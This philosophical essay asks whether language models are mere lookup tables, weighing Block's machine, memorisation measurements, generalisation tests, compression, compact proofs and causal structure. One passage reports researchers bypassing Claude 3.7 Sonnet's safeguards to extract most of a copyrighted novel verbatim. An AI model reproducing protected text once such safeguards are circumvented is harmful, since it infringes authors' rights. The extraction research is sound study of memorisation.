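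His other objections are less convincing. He asks whether "avoids" means that the explosion never happens or only that it comes too late to matter. If it can come late, a more efficient version of his machine might qualify. If it must never happen, people might fail too, since human thinking may also face such an explosion on long enough tasks. But Dennett's wording refers to the wrong quantity. Following a branch of Block's tree takes very little searching, but the size of the tree explodes. Shieber therefore restates the condition as a limit on storage, which must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. People seem to meet this condition easily, because their brains do not grow that way as they talk.

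Block also calls the amendment ad hoc because it rules out one counterexample but leaves room for others. Shieber disagrees, arguing that a ban on exponential storage is a precise way to require that the system has not memorised its replies. Block offers a further counterexample, a particle-by-particle simulation of a person, which could run for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly, without a combinatorial explosion. He admits that he doesn't fully argue that the simulation would be unintelligent, and many people would say it was intelligent. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that a related claim, about a robot that works from a description of your psychology, had gone too far.

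Most of this dispute goes away once we separate two claims. Block is right that intelligence isn't the same thing as a capacity for sensible replies, whatever the size of the universe. His opponents are also right that a real system which passes a long and unpredictable test isn't a complete table. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed only a claim of the second kind, about real systems, because he was proposing a practical test for the actual world and not a definition. On that reading, Block's machine gives us no practical reason to distrust the test. But we still need some other reason to think that whatever passes is intelligent, because a great many systems aren't complete tables.

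### What a language model can store

The size argument applies directly to language models, which Millière and Buckner say now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The argument compares this number with how much a model can store.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can store. They trained hundreds of models on random strings. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has stored something about that string. Better predictions make it possible to encode the strings in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved shows how much the model has stored.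 As the researchers added more strings, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If the same rate holds for much larger models, one with 10^12 parameters can store about 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. Even at one bit per prompt, that would cover fewer than 1 in 10^457 of the possible 100-token prompts.

Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only ordinary English. At Shieber's 5 bits a word, there are about a billion typical six-word prompts, and a 100-word reply takes 500 bits. The model would have room for a reply to every typical six-word prompt, but not to every seven-word one. This limit hardly depends on the measured rate. Computers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if the model could use all 16 for replies, it would fall just short of the room needed for seven-word prompts.

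So no such model answers long prompts from a complete table. But the same 450 gigabytes could hold about 700 billion words of compressed English, or several million novels. Millière and Buckner note that developers often train models on trillions of words. A model of this size could store much of that text, though not all of it.

Researchers have found long memorised passages in real models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. They bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96% of the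 same novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before refusing to continue.

These results limit what one can infer from a model's good answers. The size argument concerns all the prompts that people could send, but the prompts they do send are far less varied, and many are questions that others have already answered online. A model may therefore recite its answer to a famous puzzle even though it couldn't recite its answers to everything. Shieber's sampling argument has the same weakness when a judge sticks to familiar topics. The judge can address this by asking questions that nobody is likely to have written down before.

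### A few trees and a bag of tricks

Block also proposes a machine small enough to exist. He points out that his original machine is better at conversation than people are, because it never misreads a sentence or loses interest. In a long test, real people would get bored and distracted. Some would talk without listening, and others would complain about the test. He suggests that a machine might do as well as most people by combining a fairly small number of stored trees with a "bag of tricks" like the ones in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

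Block admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the purpose of his machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". But he thinks they might postpone it long enough for the machine to imitate human conversation, without making it any smarter.

The storage calculations don't rule out this hybrid, but McDermott objects that nobody has given a reason to think it would work. He suspects that people see a simple chatbot fool someone for a few minutes, imagine a program ten times as long, and assume that it would last ten times as long. In his view, shrinking the tree to a feasible size without losing the ability to pass would require solving hard problems about grammar, meaning and how conversations move between topics, and anyone who claims to have done it with simple tricks has to produce the program.

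Language models have since weakened the first part of this objection, because compact programs that hold convincing conversations now exist. But their existence doesn't settle whether they are bags of tricks. McDermott remarks that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", meaning that if any programming technique counts as a trick, one could describe every program that passes the test as a table plus tricks. For instance, the 500 rules about endings and sizes can replace the table of two-digit sums, but one can't tell from the number of rules whether they amount to a smaller table or a crude kind of arithmetic.

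In McDermott's example, a judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that he will ask about it later. A complete tree needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name he might have given. A programmer can merge them all by having the machine copy the name into a storage slot and fetch it when the judge asks. The slot also works for names the programmer never thought of, which no list of stored conversations can do, so it is more than the memory-saving trick Block could call it.

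## Generalisation as the difference between a table and an intelligent system

McDermott's storage slot, which handles names that nobody listed in advance, suggests that Block's machine might lack generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. On this proposal, generalisation distinguishes an intelligent system from a table, which returns only the answers that someone put into it.

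### Yetman's argument from unseen inputs

Yetman uses this idea to argue that language models aren't just lookup tables. A system that only looks up answers must fail on inputs unlike those it has stored, while a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them should do better. So researchers can test a model on inputs it is very unlikely to have seen in training, and if it still does well, it is probably doing something other than lookup. Yetman accepts that models sometimes look answers up, but denies that they always do.

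His main example, besides a network that plays the board game Othello, is an experiment that Patel and Pavlick published in 2022. They gave a GPT language model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen mixes (orange is 255, 165, 0). The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because Patel and Pavlick counted only exact matches, so they marked "wine" wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

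The model might have memorised colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also tested it on a rotated version of the codes. Every code now had a different name, but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. For example, moving each code's three numbers one place along would turn orange into 0, 255, 165 and red into 0, 255, 0, which are exactly as far apart as the original codes. The model scored 36% on the rotated codes. It scored 13% when they scrambled the pairs of names and codes at random, which destroyed the relations between colours.

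Memorised codes can't explain the 36%, because the memorised names would now be wrong. The model must have used something about how colours relate to each other. But even with three guesses per colour, it missed nearly two thirds of them, so its map of the colours was rough at best. A few crude rules picked up from the sixty examples might have scored just as well.

The AI researcher François Chollet builds generalisation into his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet describes language models as a big curve fitted to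 a very large dataset. He thinks they work by "memorization and interpolation", and that this is useful as long as they don't have to adapt to novelty.

Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who grants that language models handle new inputs but thinks they mostly do so by interpolation, which means answering new questions that closely resemble the training examples. Extrapolation would mean answering questions from areas that the training data hardly covered. As evidence, such sceptics point out that superficially rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse.

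### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) proposes a mechanism that would explain this, which he calls approximate retrieval. A database returns exactly what it stores, but a language model reconstructs a continuation word by word from probabilities, so it combines pieces of its training data. He thinks this explains both the apparent creativity of language models and their tendency to make things up.

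It also makes good answers hard to interpret. Kambhampati compares the problem to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it, but now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

His research group tested GPT-4 on planning problems, including Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. When the researchers renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, its performance fell steeply, although such changes don't affect ordinary planning programs. This is good evidence that GPT-4, a model from 2023, relied on familiar wording, but it doesn't show how later models plan.

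Kambhampati also argues that if further training on planning problems made a model better at them, it would do so only by turning planning into retrieval. That doesn't follow, because a model could learn either a store of plans or a planning procedure from the same examples. Researchers could repeat the renaming test to help find out which it had learned.

Walid Saba, whom Yetman discusses, similarly compares language models to a "fuzzy" table that groups inputs with shared features and gives them similar outputs. The translator that sorts words by their letter pairs works like this, and Yetman replied that its buckets are already representations.

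But a representation can be poor. "Kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), as many as "kitty" does. A translator that counts shared pairs and has no entry for "kitchen" would therefore translate it as *chaton* too. Its buckets represent spelling, which is an unreliable guide to meaning. So whether a system retrieves matters less than whether it retrieves by the features that determine the right answer. The renaming test checks this by changing the words in a planning problem but nothing that a plan depends on.

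Even when language models memorise text, they do so less exactly than a lookup table would. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, found that models memorise a passage partly by assembling it from similar passages. A near-copy in the training data could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A test question may therefore not be new to a model even if exact copies of it were removed from the training data.

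### Reaching the school by an unfamiliar route

Even when an input is certainly new, a right answer has several possible explanations. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work by a memorised route when her partner calls and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If all we know is that she later arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every possible route until she found the school, or taken every right turn, which always works in her city. She may have done the latter without having the rule in mind, simply because she turns right out of habit when she is lost.

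Failure is just as hard to interpret. Maha might have a perfect map and still not reach the school because roadworks block every route. Likewise, GPT-4's failures on the renamed problems might come partly from trouble keeping track of strange names, not only from an inability to plan.

Maha's success rules out a memorised route but doesn't show which of the other methods she used. Yetman therefore thinks that tests with new inputs can make the lookup-table view very implausible, but that researchers have to look inside a model to establish that it uses representations.

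### Problems that nobody had solved

In research mathematics, one can ask a model questions whose answers nobody knows. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced a test of this kind in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 to spend on it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra settled three more.

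One of these five conjectures concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Repeated doubling always produces such a set, but the largest of its n numbers is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

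Astra can't have memorised a solution, because nobody had one. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, but all the models Epoch had tested had published knowledge cutoffs before the first of these solutions.

A problem thought to be open may already have been solved, so its status needs to be checked. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, a student announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. The proof alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or reproduced it.

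The results on open problems rule out retrieval of a complete stored answer, but not recombination of stored ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to recognise which ideas are new. They also describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in ways that can count as genuine research.

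Some AI results seem to lie towards the research end. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Astra disproved one of the 68 conjectures six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the disproofs. That would be surprising if Astra were adapting a single stored template.

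Kambhampati could reply that these systems fit his own recommendation to have a language model guess and a separate program check the guesses. The models in Epoch AI's test could use Lean, computer algebra software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Some of their success may have come from search, like Maha trying every route. But blind search wouldn't get far, because the number of possible proofs, like the number of possible conversations, grows exponentially with length. The guesses must have been very good, and checking them doesn't explain why. If this is still approximate retrieval, then so is a lot of human mathematics, and the label no longer implies a lack of intelligence.

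### A table with nothing left out

Yetman's argument works against real tables because they have gaps, but Block's machine has none. If the judge invents a card game and asks for a move, the machine has an entry for it. The machine will even seem to learn. If the judge explains the rules and corrects an early mistake, it will play better, because its programmers wrote the replies of someone who had learned the game.

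Generalisation is a relation between a system and its training history, and two systems with different histories can now do exactly the same things. This is an objection to a defence that supporters of the proposal might offer, which is that Block's machine isn't intelligent because it never has to generalise.

Suppose one network trains on a random half of the 10,000 two-digit sums, learns to carry, and gets the other half right. A second network trains on all 10,000 and happens to end up with exactly the same weights. Only the first has generalised to new two-digit sums, because the second was trained on all of them. But the two networks perform the same calculations and give the same answers, so if the first can add, the second can too.

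Good performance on new sums is therefore excellent evidence that a network has learned a method, but it isn't what makes the network's processing a method. If Block is right that intelligence depends on a system's processing, two systems with the same processing must be equally intelligent, whatever data they were trained on.

### Whether a system's history can help

One could reject Block's view here and insist that a system's history matters in itself. Chollet's 2019 account suggests how this might work. He distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. Block's programmers dealt with every possible input when they wrote the table, so nothing the judge types is new to them, and all the machine's skill came from them.

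This test rules out Block's original machine, as he wants, but not the one that came into existence by cosmic accident. That machine had no programmers and no training, so every input is new to it, and it replies sensibly to all of them. If generalisation is just correct performance on inputs that weren't in the training data, the accidental table generalises perfectly.

If a system generalises only when it does well on new inputs because of what it learned from old ones, then the accidental table is merely lucky and doesn't generalise. But this condition also excludes accidental copies of people. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact replica of him. He thought the replica would have no thoughts, because it had never had any contact with the things its words seem to be about. That is a defensible view about what the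 replica's words mean, but it is harder to accept about intelligence, since the replica would go on to solve new problems just as Davidson would have. If the replica is intelligent and the accidental table is not, their histories can't explain the difference, because neither has a history of learning.

A defender could instead ask what a system would do outside its present range. Column addition already works on longer numbers, whereas a table of sums would need new entries. This difference is real and doesn't depend on the past, but it comes from how each system is built, so the defender is now appealing to processing instead of history.

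### Why general agents contain world models

A mathematical result seems to connect general competence with what is inside a system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states, such as a robot in a building. Each action the agent takes in a given state has some probability of leading to each other state. The paper uses "world model" to mean an estimate of these probabilities, not a record of the current situation.

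The agent receives goals made of steps, such as reaching one room and then another, and a goal may also offer alternatives. The number n is the largest number of steps in the goals. The number δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. With δ = 0.1, for instance, it achieves each goal with at least 90% of the highest probability that any agent could manage. The theorem is that anyone who knows only which action the agent chooses in each situation can estimate every probability P with an error of at most

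√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on choices between alternatives. In a simplified case, suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We offer the agent two goals, that the door opens on at most k of 100 pulls or that it opens on more than k, and make it commit to one with its first action. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. When k is small, it chooses the second goal, and as we raise k, it eventually switches to the first. If it switches at around 70, we can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the probability is about 0.7.

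For a probability of 0.7 and goals of 101 steps, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.065 if the agent is perfect. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still reveals the probability to within about 0.02 if its goals have 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it performs perfectly.

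They also tested the idea on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them. The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is an attempt to remove this restriction.

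A complete table satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't supply the missing argument against tables. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any mapping from histories and goals to actions, regardless of how it works inside. A table that lists the best action for every situation and goal is such a mapping. It can even be finite, because in a finite environment the best next action depends only on the current state and on how much of the goal is left. The table therefore counts as a general agent, and it contains a world model in the theorem's sense, because one could work out the environment's probabilities from its entries.

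Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure relies only on those choices, so it extracts the same model from any two agents that always choose alike, even if one plans and the other looks up every choice in a table. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a book of tide tables, although the book does not think about the moon.

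The theorem shows that any generally competent agent must contain this information. A complete table can spread it over an astronomical number of entries. A real network has no room for that many, so if it is competent enough for the theorem to apply, it must hold the information in a much more compact form.

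## Compression as the difference between a table and an intelligent system

A real network's limited storage suggests another account of what Block's machine lacks. The machine gives a vast number of right answers, but it must store each one separately. A person can answer as many questions correctly with an ordinary brain. According to the compression proposal, intelligence is the ability to produce many right answers from a short description. A system's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down.

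The compression criterion avoids a problem with the generalisation criterion, which depends on a system's history. Two networks with the same weights have the same description length, whatever examples they were trained on, and a table that arose by cosmic accident has the same description length as an identical one that people wrote.

### From Turing's test to a ratio

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) added the requirement that a machine hold a compressed representation of the subjects it talks about, as well as converse well. A lookup table has no such representation. A judge can't check for one by typing questions, and Dowe and Hajek described the extension as "non-behavioural" in the title of the paper's 1998 version. In Block's terms, they had accepted psychologism, as Dennett did when he proposed a limit on the growth of search.

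In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed replacing the conversation in Turing's test with a score for how much a program compresses a standard body of text. He argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the test, because it requires matching how people really write, while a machine can pass by answering as the judge expects a person to answer, even if those expectations are wrong.

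Kang-Sin Choi turned the idea into a formula in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, which dates from April 2026. The intelligence density of a system is

log₂ N / C,

where C is its description length in bits and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you write the other in fewer bits. A table with m entries of b bits each has N = m and C = mb, so its density is log₂ m / (mb). Doubling the number of entries doubles the bottom of this fraction but adds only 1 to the top, so the density of a growing table sinks towards zero.

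Choi applies the formula to a version of Block's machine that stores one reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table has 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, and its density is about 10^−400.

The density at any one size can be misleading, though. By Choi's count, a single logic gate has two outputs and about 4 bits of structure, which gives it a density of 0.25. A language model with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each would score at most about a billionth on outputs of 1,000 tokens. Choi therefore relies on how the density changes as the subject gets larger. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and knows a subject if its description stays the same length while that number grows without limit. The gate fails this test because there are no larger cases for it to handle.

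### Adding modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 is a good task for comparing the two kinds of system, and researchers have trained many small networks on similar tasks. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, here one with hours numbered 0 to 112. If the total reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A table that lists the pairs in a fixed order needs to store only the answers, which take 7 bits each, or 89,383 bits in total. The Python program `print((int(input())+int(input()))%113)` gives the same answers and is 38 characters long, or 304 bits. On Choi's formula, the table scores about 0.00015 and the program about 0.045.

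The gap widens quickly as the modulus grows, because the table grows slightly faster than the square of the modulus, while the program only needs room for a longer number.

| Modulus | Entries | Bits per entry | Table, in bits | Program, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 12,769 | 7 | 89,383 | 304 |
| 1,009 | 1,018,081 | 10 | 10,180,810 | 312 |
| 1,000,003 | about 10^12 | 20 | about 2 × 10^13 | 336 |

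Heuristics fall between a table and an intelligent system. The 500 rules about endings and sizes for ordinary two-digit sums fit into 3,600 bits if each of the 100 ending rules takes 4 bits and each of the 400 size rules takes 8. A table of the same 10,000 sums takes 80,000 bits. But for numbers up to 999, the same method needs 40,000 size rules. The number of size rules grows a hundredfold with each extra digit, just as the number of table entries does. So although the rules take far fewer bits than a table, they are just a smaller table by Choi's test of growth.

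### Prediction and the blurry JPEG

Compression matters for language models because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. If a model assigns the next word a probability of p, a standard coding method can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The error that training reduces is the average number of bits per word, so training a language model also makes it a better compressor.

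Delétang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) with Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. They used its predictions to compress fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photograph fragments to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

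These figures leave out the size of the model, which anyone decompressing the files would also need. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 140 gigabytes, while each test dataset was about a gigabyte, so compressing the test data saves no space once the model is counted. The model is still much smaller than its training text, which was 1.4 trillion tokens, or several terabytes.

The writer Ted Chiang drew a sceptical conclusion from the link between language models and compression in his essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail. Chiang recalls a photocopier at a German building company that copied a house plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. The copier saved space by storing a single image for patches that looked alike. Chiang thinks a chatbot similarly makes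 things up because it has kept only an approximate copy of the web and fills the gaps with something plausible.

But Chiang also describes how compression could lead to something better. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would probably be to discover the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. He thought GPT-3, a 2020 model, hadn't discovered those principles. It nearly always got two-digit sums right but got five-digit sums right only about 10% of the time, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying digits.

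The calculator example is a reply to the JPEG comparison. A system without enough room to store all its examples has to store what they have in common, which is what a good representation of a subject captures. Compression may therefore be how representations form. Some researchers give a similar explanation for why certain networks switch from memorising to computing during training.

This reply seems right about what compression can do, but the photocopier also compressed its input. It saved space by using the fact that patches of a page often look alike, which has nothing to do with the sizes of rooms. A system can compress a good deal by using regularities that don't determine the right answers. So one also needs to know which regularities a system uses, and one can't learn that from the size of a file.

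### Measuring a mechanism by the length of a proof

Measuring how much work it takes to prove that a network gives right answers can help show how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

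Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without understanding the network by running it on every input, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations here. This is also the only way to check a table, since any entry might be wrong. By contrast, someone who knows what the symbols in the one-line Python program mean can see that it is right for every pair of numbers without checking each pair.

Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes. They found that their networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would get, then copy the number that gets the most attention to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. With facts like these, one can divide the inputs into groups and check only the worst case in each.

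A proof that used part of this explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3% and took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the network on every input. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is only approximately true of the network. The real weights differ from the simplified picture in many small ways, and a proof has to cover the case where these differences combine as badly as possible. In one case, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, and the worst-case error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They regard such errors, which have no pattern that can be used in a proof, as the main obstacle to the method. They also found that proofs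 of the same length tended to give better guarantees when the network fitted the explanation more closely.

Researchers can use the method to grade an explanation however it was found, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for these networks, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either description. They found structure that both teams had missed, and for permutations of five objects their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

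In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the middle layer in such networks, but had confirmed what the layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's units work like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, this description was off by 3% to 5%, but the quick proof they built on it guaranteed only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the part of the calculation.

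So a true explanation may still lead to a weak proof. A short proof with a strong guarantee is good evidence that a network isn't a table, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody knows how the small errors cancel out. These networks are also tiny, and errors have more chances to build up in a large one.

### Small systems with many right answers

Many compact systems are obviously not intelligent. A thermostat follows a one-line rule, and Choi could dismiss it in the same way as the logic gate, because it has only two responses and no larger subject to extend them to. A pocket calculator is a harder case because it gives an enormous number of right answers from a short set of rules. Anyone who accepts that Levesque's pamphlet teaches a person to add may agree that a calculator can add, but few people would call it intelligent.

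A circuit that adds whole numbers in one go needs about twice as many parts for numbers twice as long, so its description grows with the numbers. Choi concludes that it computes sums without knowing addition. Choi holds that a small circuit does know addition if it works through the digits one at a time and keeps its notes on outside storage, because the notes don't count as part of the system. This distinction is odd, since both circuits carry digits.

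Dowe, who had proposed the compression requirement with Hajek, later helped to produce a difficult case for it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez Orallo, 2012) describes a program from 2003 that took standard IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, yet on some tests it scored above 100, the human average. Its programmers had noticed that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number, and the program could do nothing outside those formats. A supporter of the compression proposal can reply that a system must give right answers on many unrelated subjects, a requirement that rules out both this program and the calculator.

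Block's particle-by-particle simulation of a person would meet this stronger condition. He also describes a machine that simulates the person's neurons and another that simulates their psychological mechanisms. Each of the three contains a description of the person at one moment and a theory for calculating what happens next. A human body contains very roughly 10^29 elementary particles, so at 100 bits each the particle machine would need about 10^31 bits for its initial description. That is far more than anyone could store, but far less than the 10^750 paths in Block's tree. The other two machines would need much less.

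Block thinks none of the three would be intelligent. When the particle machine imitates you doing philosophy, he says, it is only computing trajectories. For the psychological version, he replaces the computer in the robot's head with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person inside works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

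These examples would show that broad, compact competence isn't enough for intelligence, but only if Block's verdicts are right. He reports an objection from the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. The particle machine may seem mindless for the same bad reason. Whether it thinks is an open question, so the calculator and IQ program are better evidence against the simplest form of the compression proposal.

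### Which description to measure

The proposal also needs to specify which description of a system counts. Measuring everything the system stores gives the wrong result for networks. In the modulo-59 networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the middle layer alone has 131,072 weights. A table of all 3,481 sums would take 20,886 bits, so the network is larger than the table even if each weight takes a single bit. Yet its middle layer works by a short mathematical rule spread across hundreds of units. Choi's test of growth doesn't help here, because this network only adds modulo 59.

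One might instead measure the length of the shortest program that behaves in the same way. The network would then score better, but so would the table. A few lines of code can print the whole table of sums modulo 113, so by this measure the table is nearly as compact as the program that adds. The same is true of Block's machine if its programmers derive every reply from a theory of Aunt Bertha, because that theory and an instruction to apply it to every possible conversation together describe the whole table. Software produces McDermott's table from a computational model of a mind, so the table has a description hardly longer than the model's. Choi gives Block's machine a tiny score only because he counts every stored entry.

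Description length also depends on the language of the description. The 38-character program is short partly because Python already has built-in commands for reading and adding numbers. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for Block's entire table. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of any shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Comparisons of how description length grows therefore hold in either language. But Block's machine is a single finite object, and for the invented language the fixed amount is about as large as the table. The sensible remedy is to choose an ordinary language before looking at the system.

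The proposal depends on the shortest description of how a system gets its answers. Compact proofs come close to measuring this, because they must be about the network's actual weights. For a table, even the best proof has to cover every entry, so checking it is no quicker than trying every input.

Even this kind of compression isn't sufficient for intelligence, since the calculator has it and isn't intelligent. It is necessary in practice, because no physical system could store a table of everything a person could say. But it isn't part of what intelligence is. If someone with a perfect memory learned a billion answers by heart, a description of how she answers questions would get much longer, but she would be no less intelligent.

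Compression is best treated as evidence. When a system gives far more right answers than it has room to store, it must be using some regularity in its subject. That regularity may be the rule that makes the answers right, or a resemblance like the one that caused the photocopier's errors. To tell which, one has to find out how each part of the system contributes to the answer. In a note on his simulators, Block similarly says that some systems of this kind are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours, and he doesn't mention their size.

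## Causal structure as the difference between a table and an intelligent system

In his note on the simulators, Block calls the robot with the manual unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. He thinks some other machines run by symbol-shuffling little people would be intelligent. He says he can't defend the claim there, and doesn't apply it to his lookup table.

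Taken literally, this standard is too narrow, because Block counts his Martians as intelligent even though their mechanisms differ from ours. A better standard is that an intelligent system has internal states that stand for features of the problem it is solving, and that these states affect one another and the output as those features require. In column addition, for example, the carried 1 in 36 + 59 stands for the ten in 6 + 9 = 15, and it makes the tens digit of the answer a 9 rather than an 8.

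### When a state stands for something

Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature, though he doesn't claim that all of them are necessary. One is that the state carries information about the feature, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The standard measure is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows Y. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 need a carry, so someone who hasn't seen the digits has about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the carry. A mark that is always right about the carry removes all of it. Yetman only asks that the amount be above zero, which is easy to satisfy.

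His other conditions are harder to meet. The system must be able to use the information, as a driver uses a map of Toronto to find her way. Using the map only to mop up spilt milk would not count, because that makes no use of its information about the streets. Using the information must also enable robust behaviour, which would stay much the same if circumstances were slightly different. Finally, the state must be one of the causes of that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does with the map has anything to do with ink.

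Yetman compares these conditions with three that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies her criteria to a network that compares two pairs of faces. One internal variable records whether the faces in a pair have the same expression. If it records "same" for two different expressions, that mistake helps explain why the network's answer is wrong.

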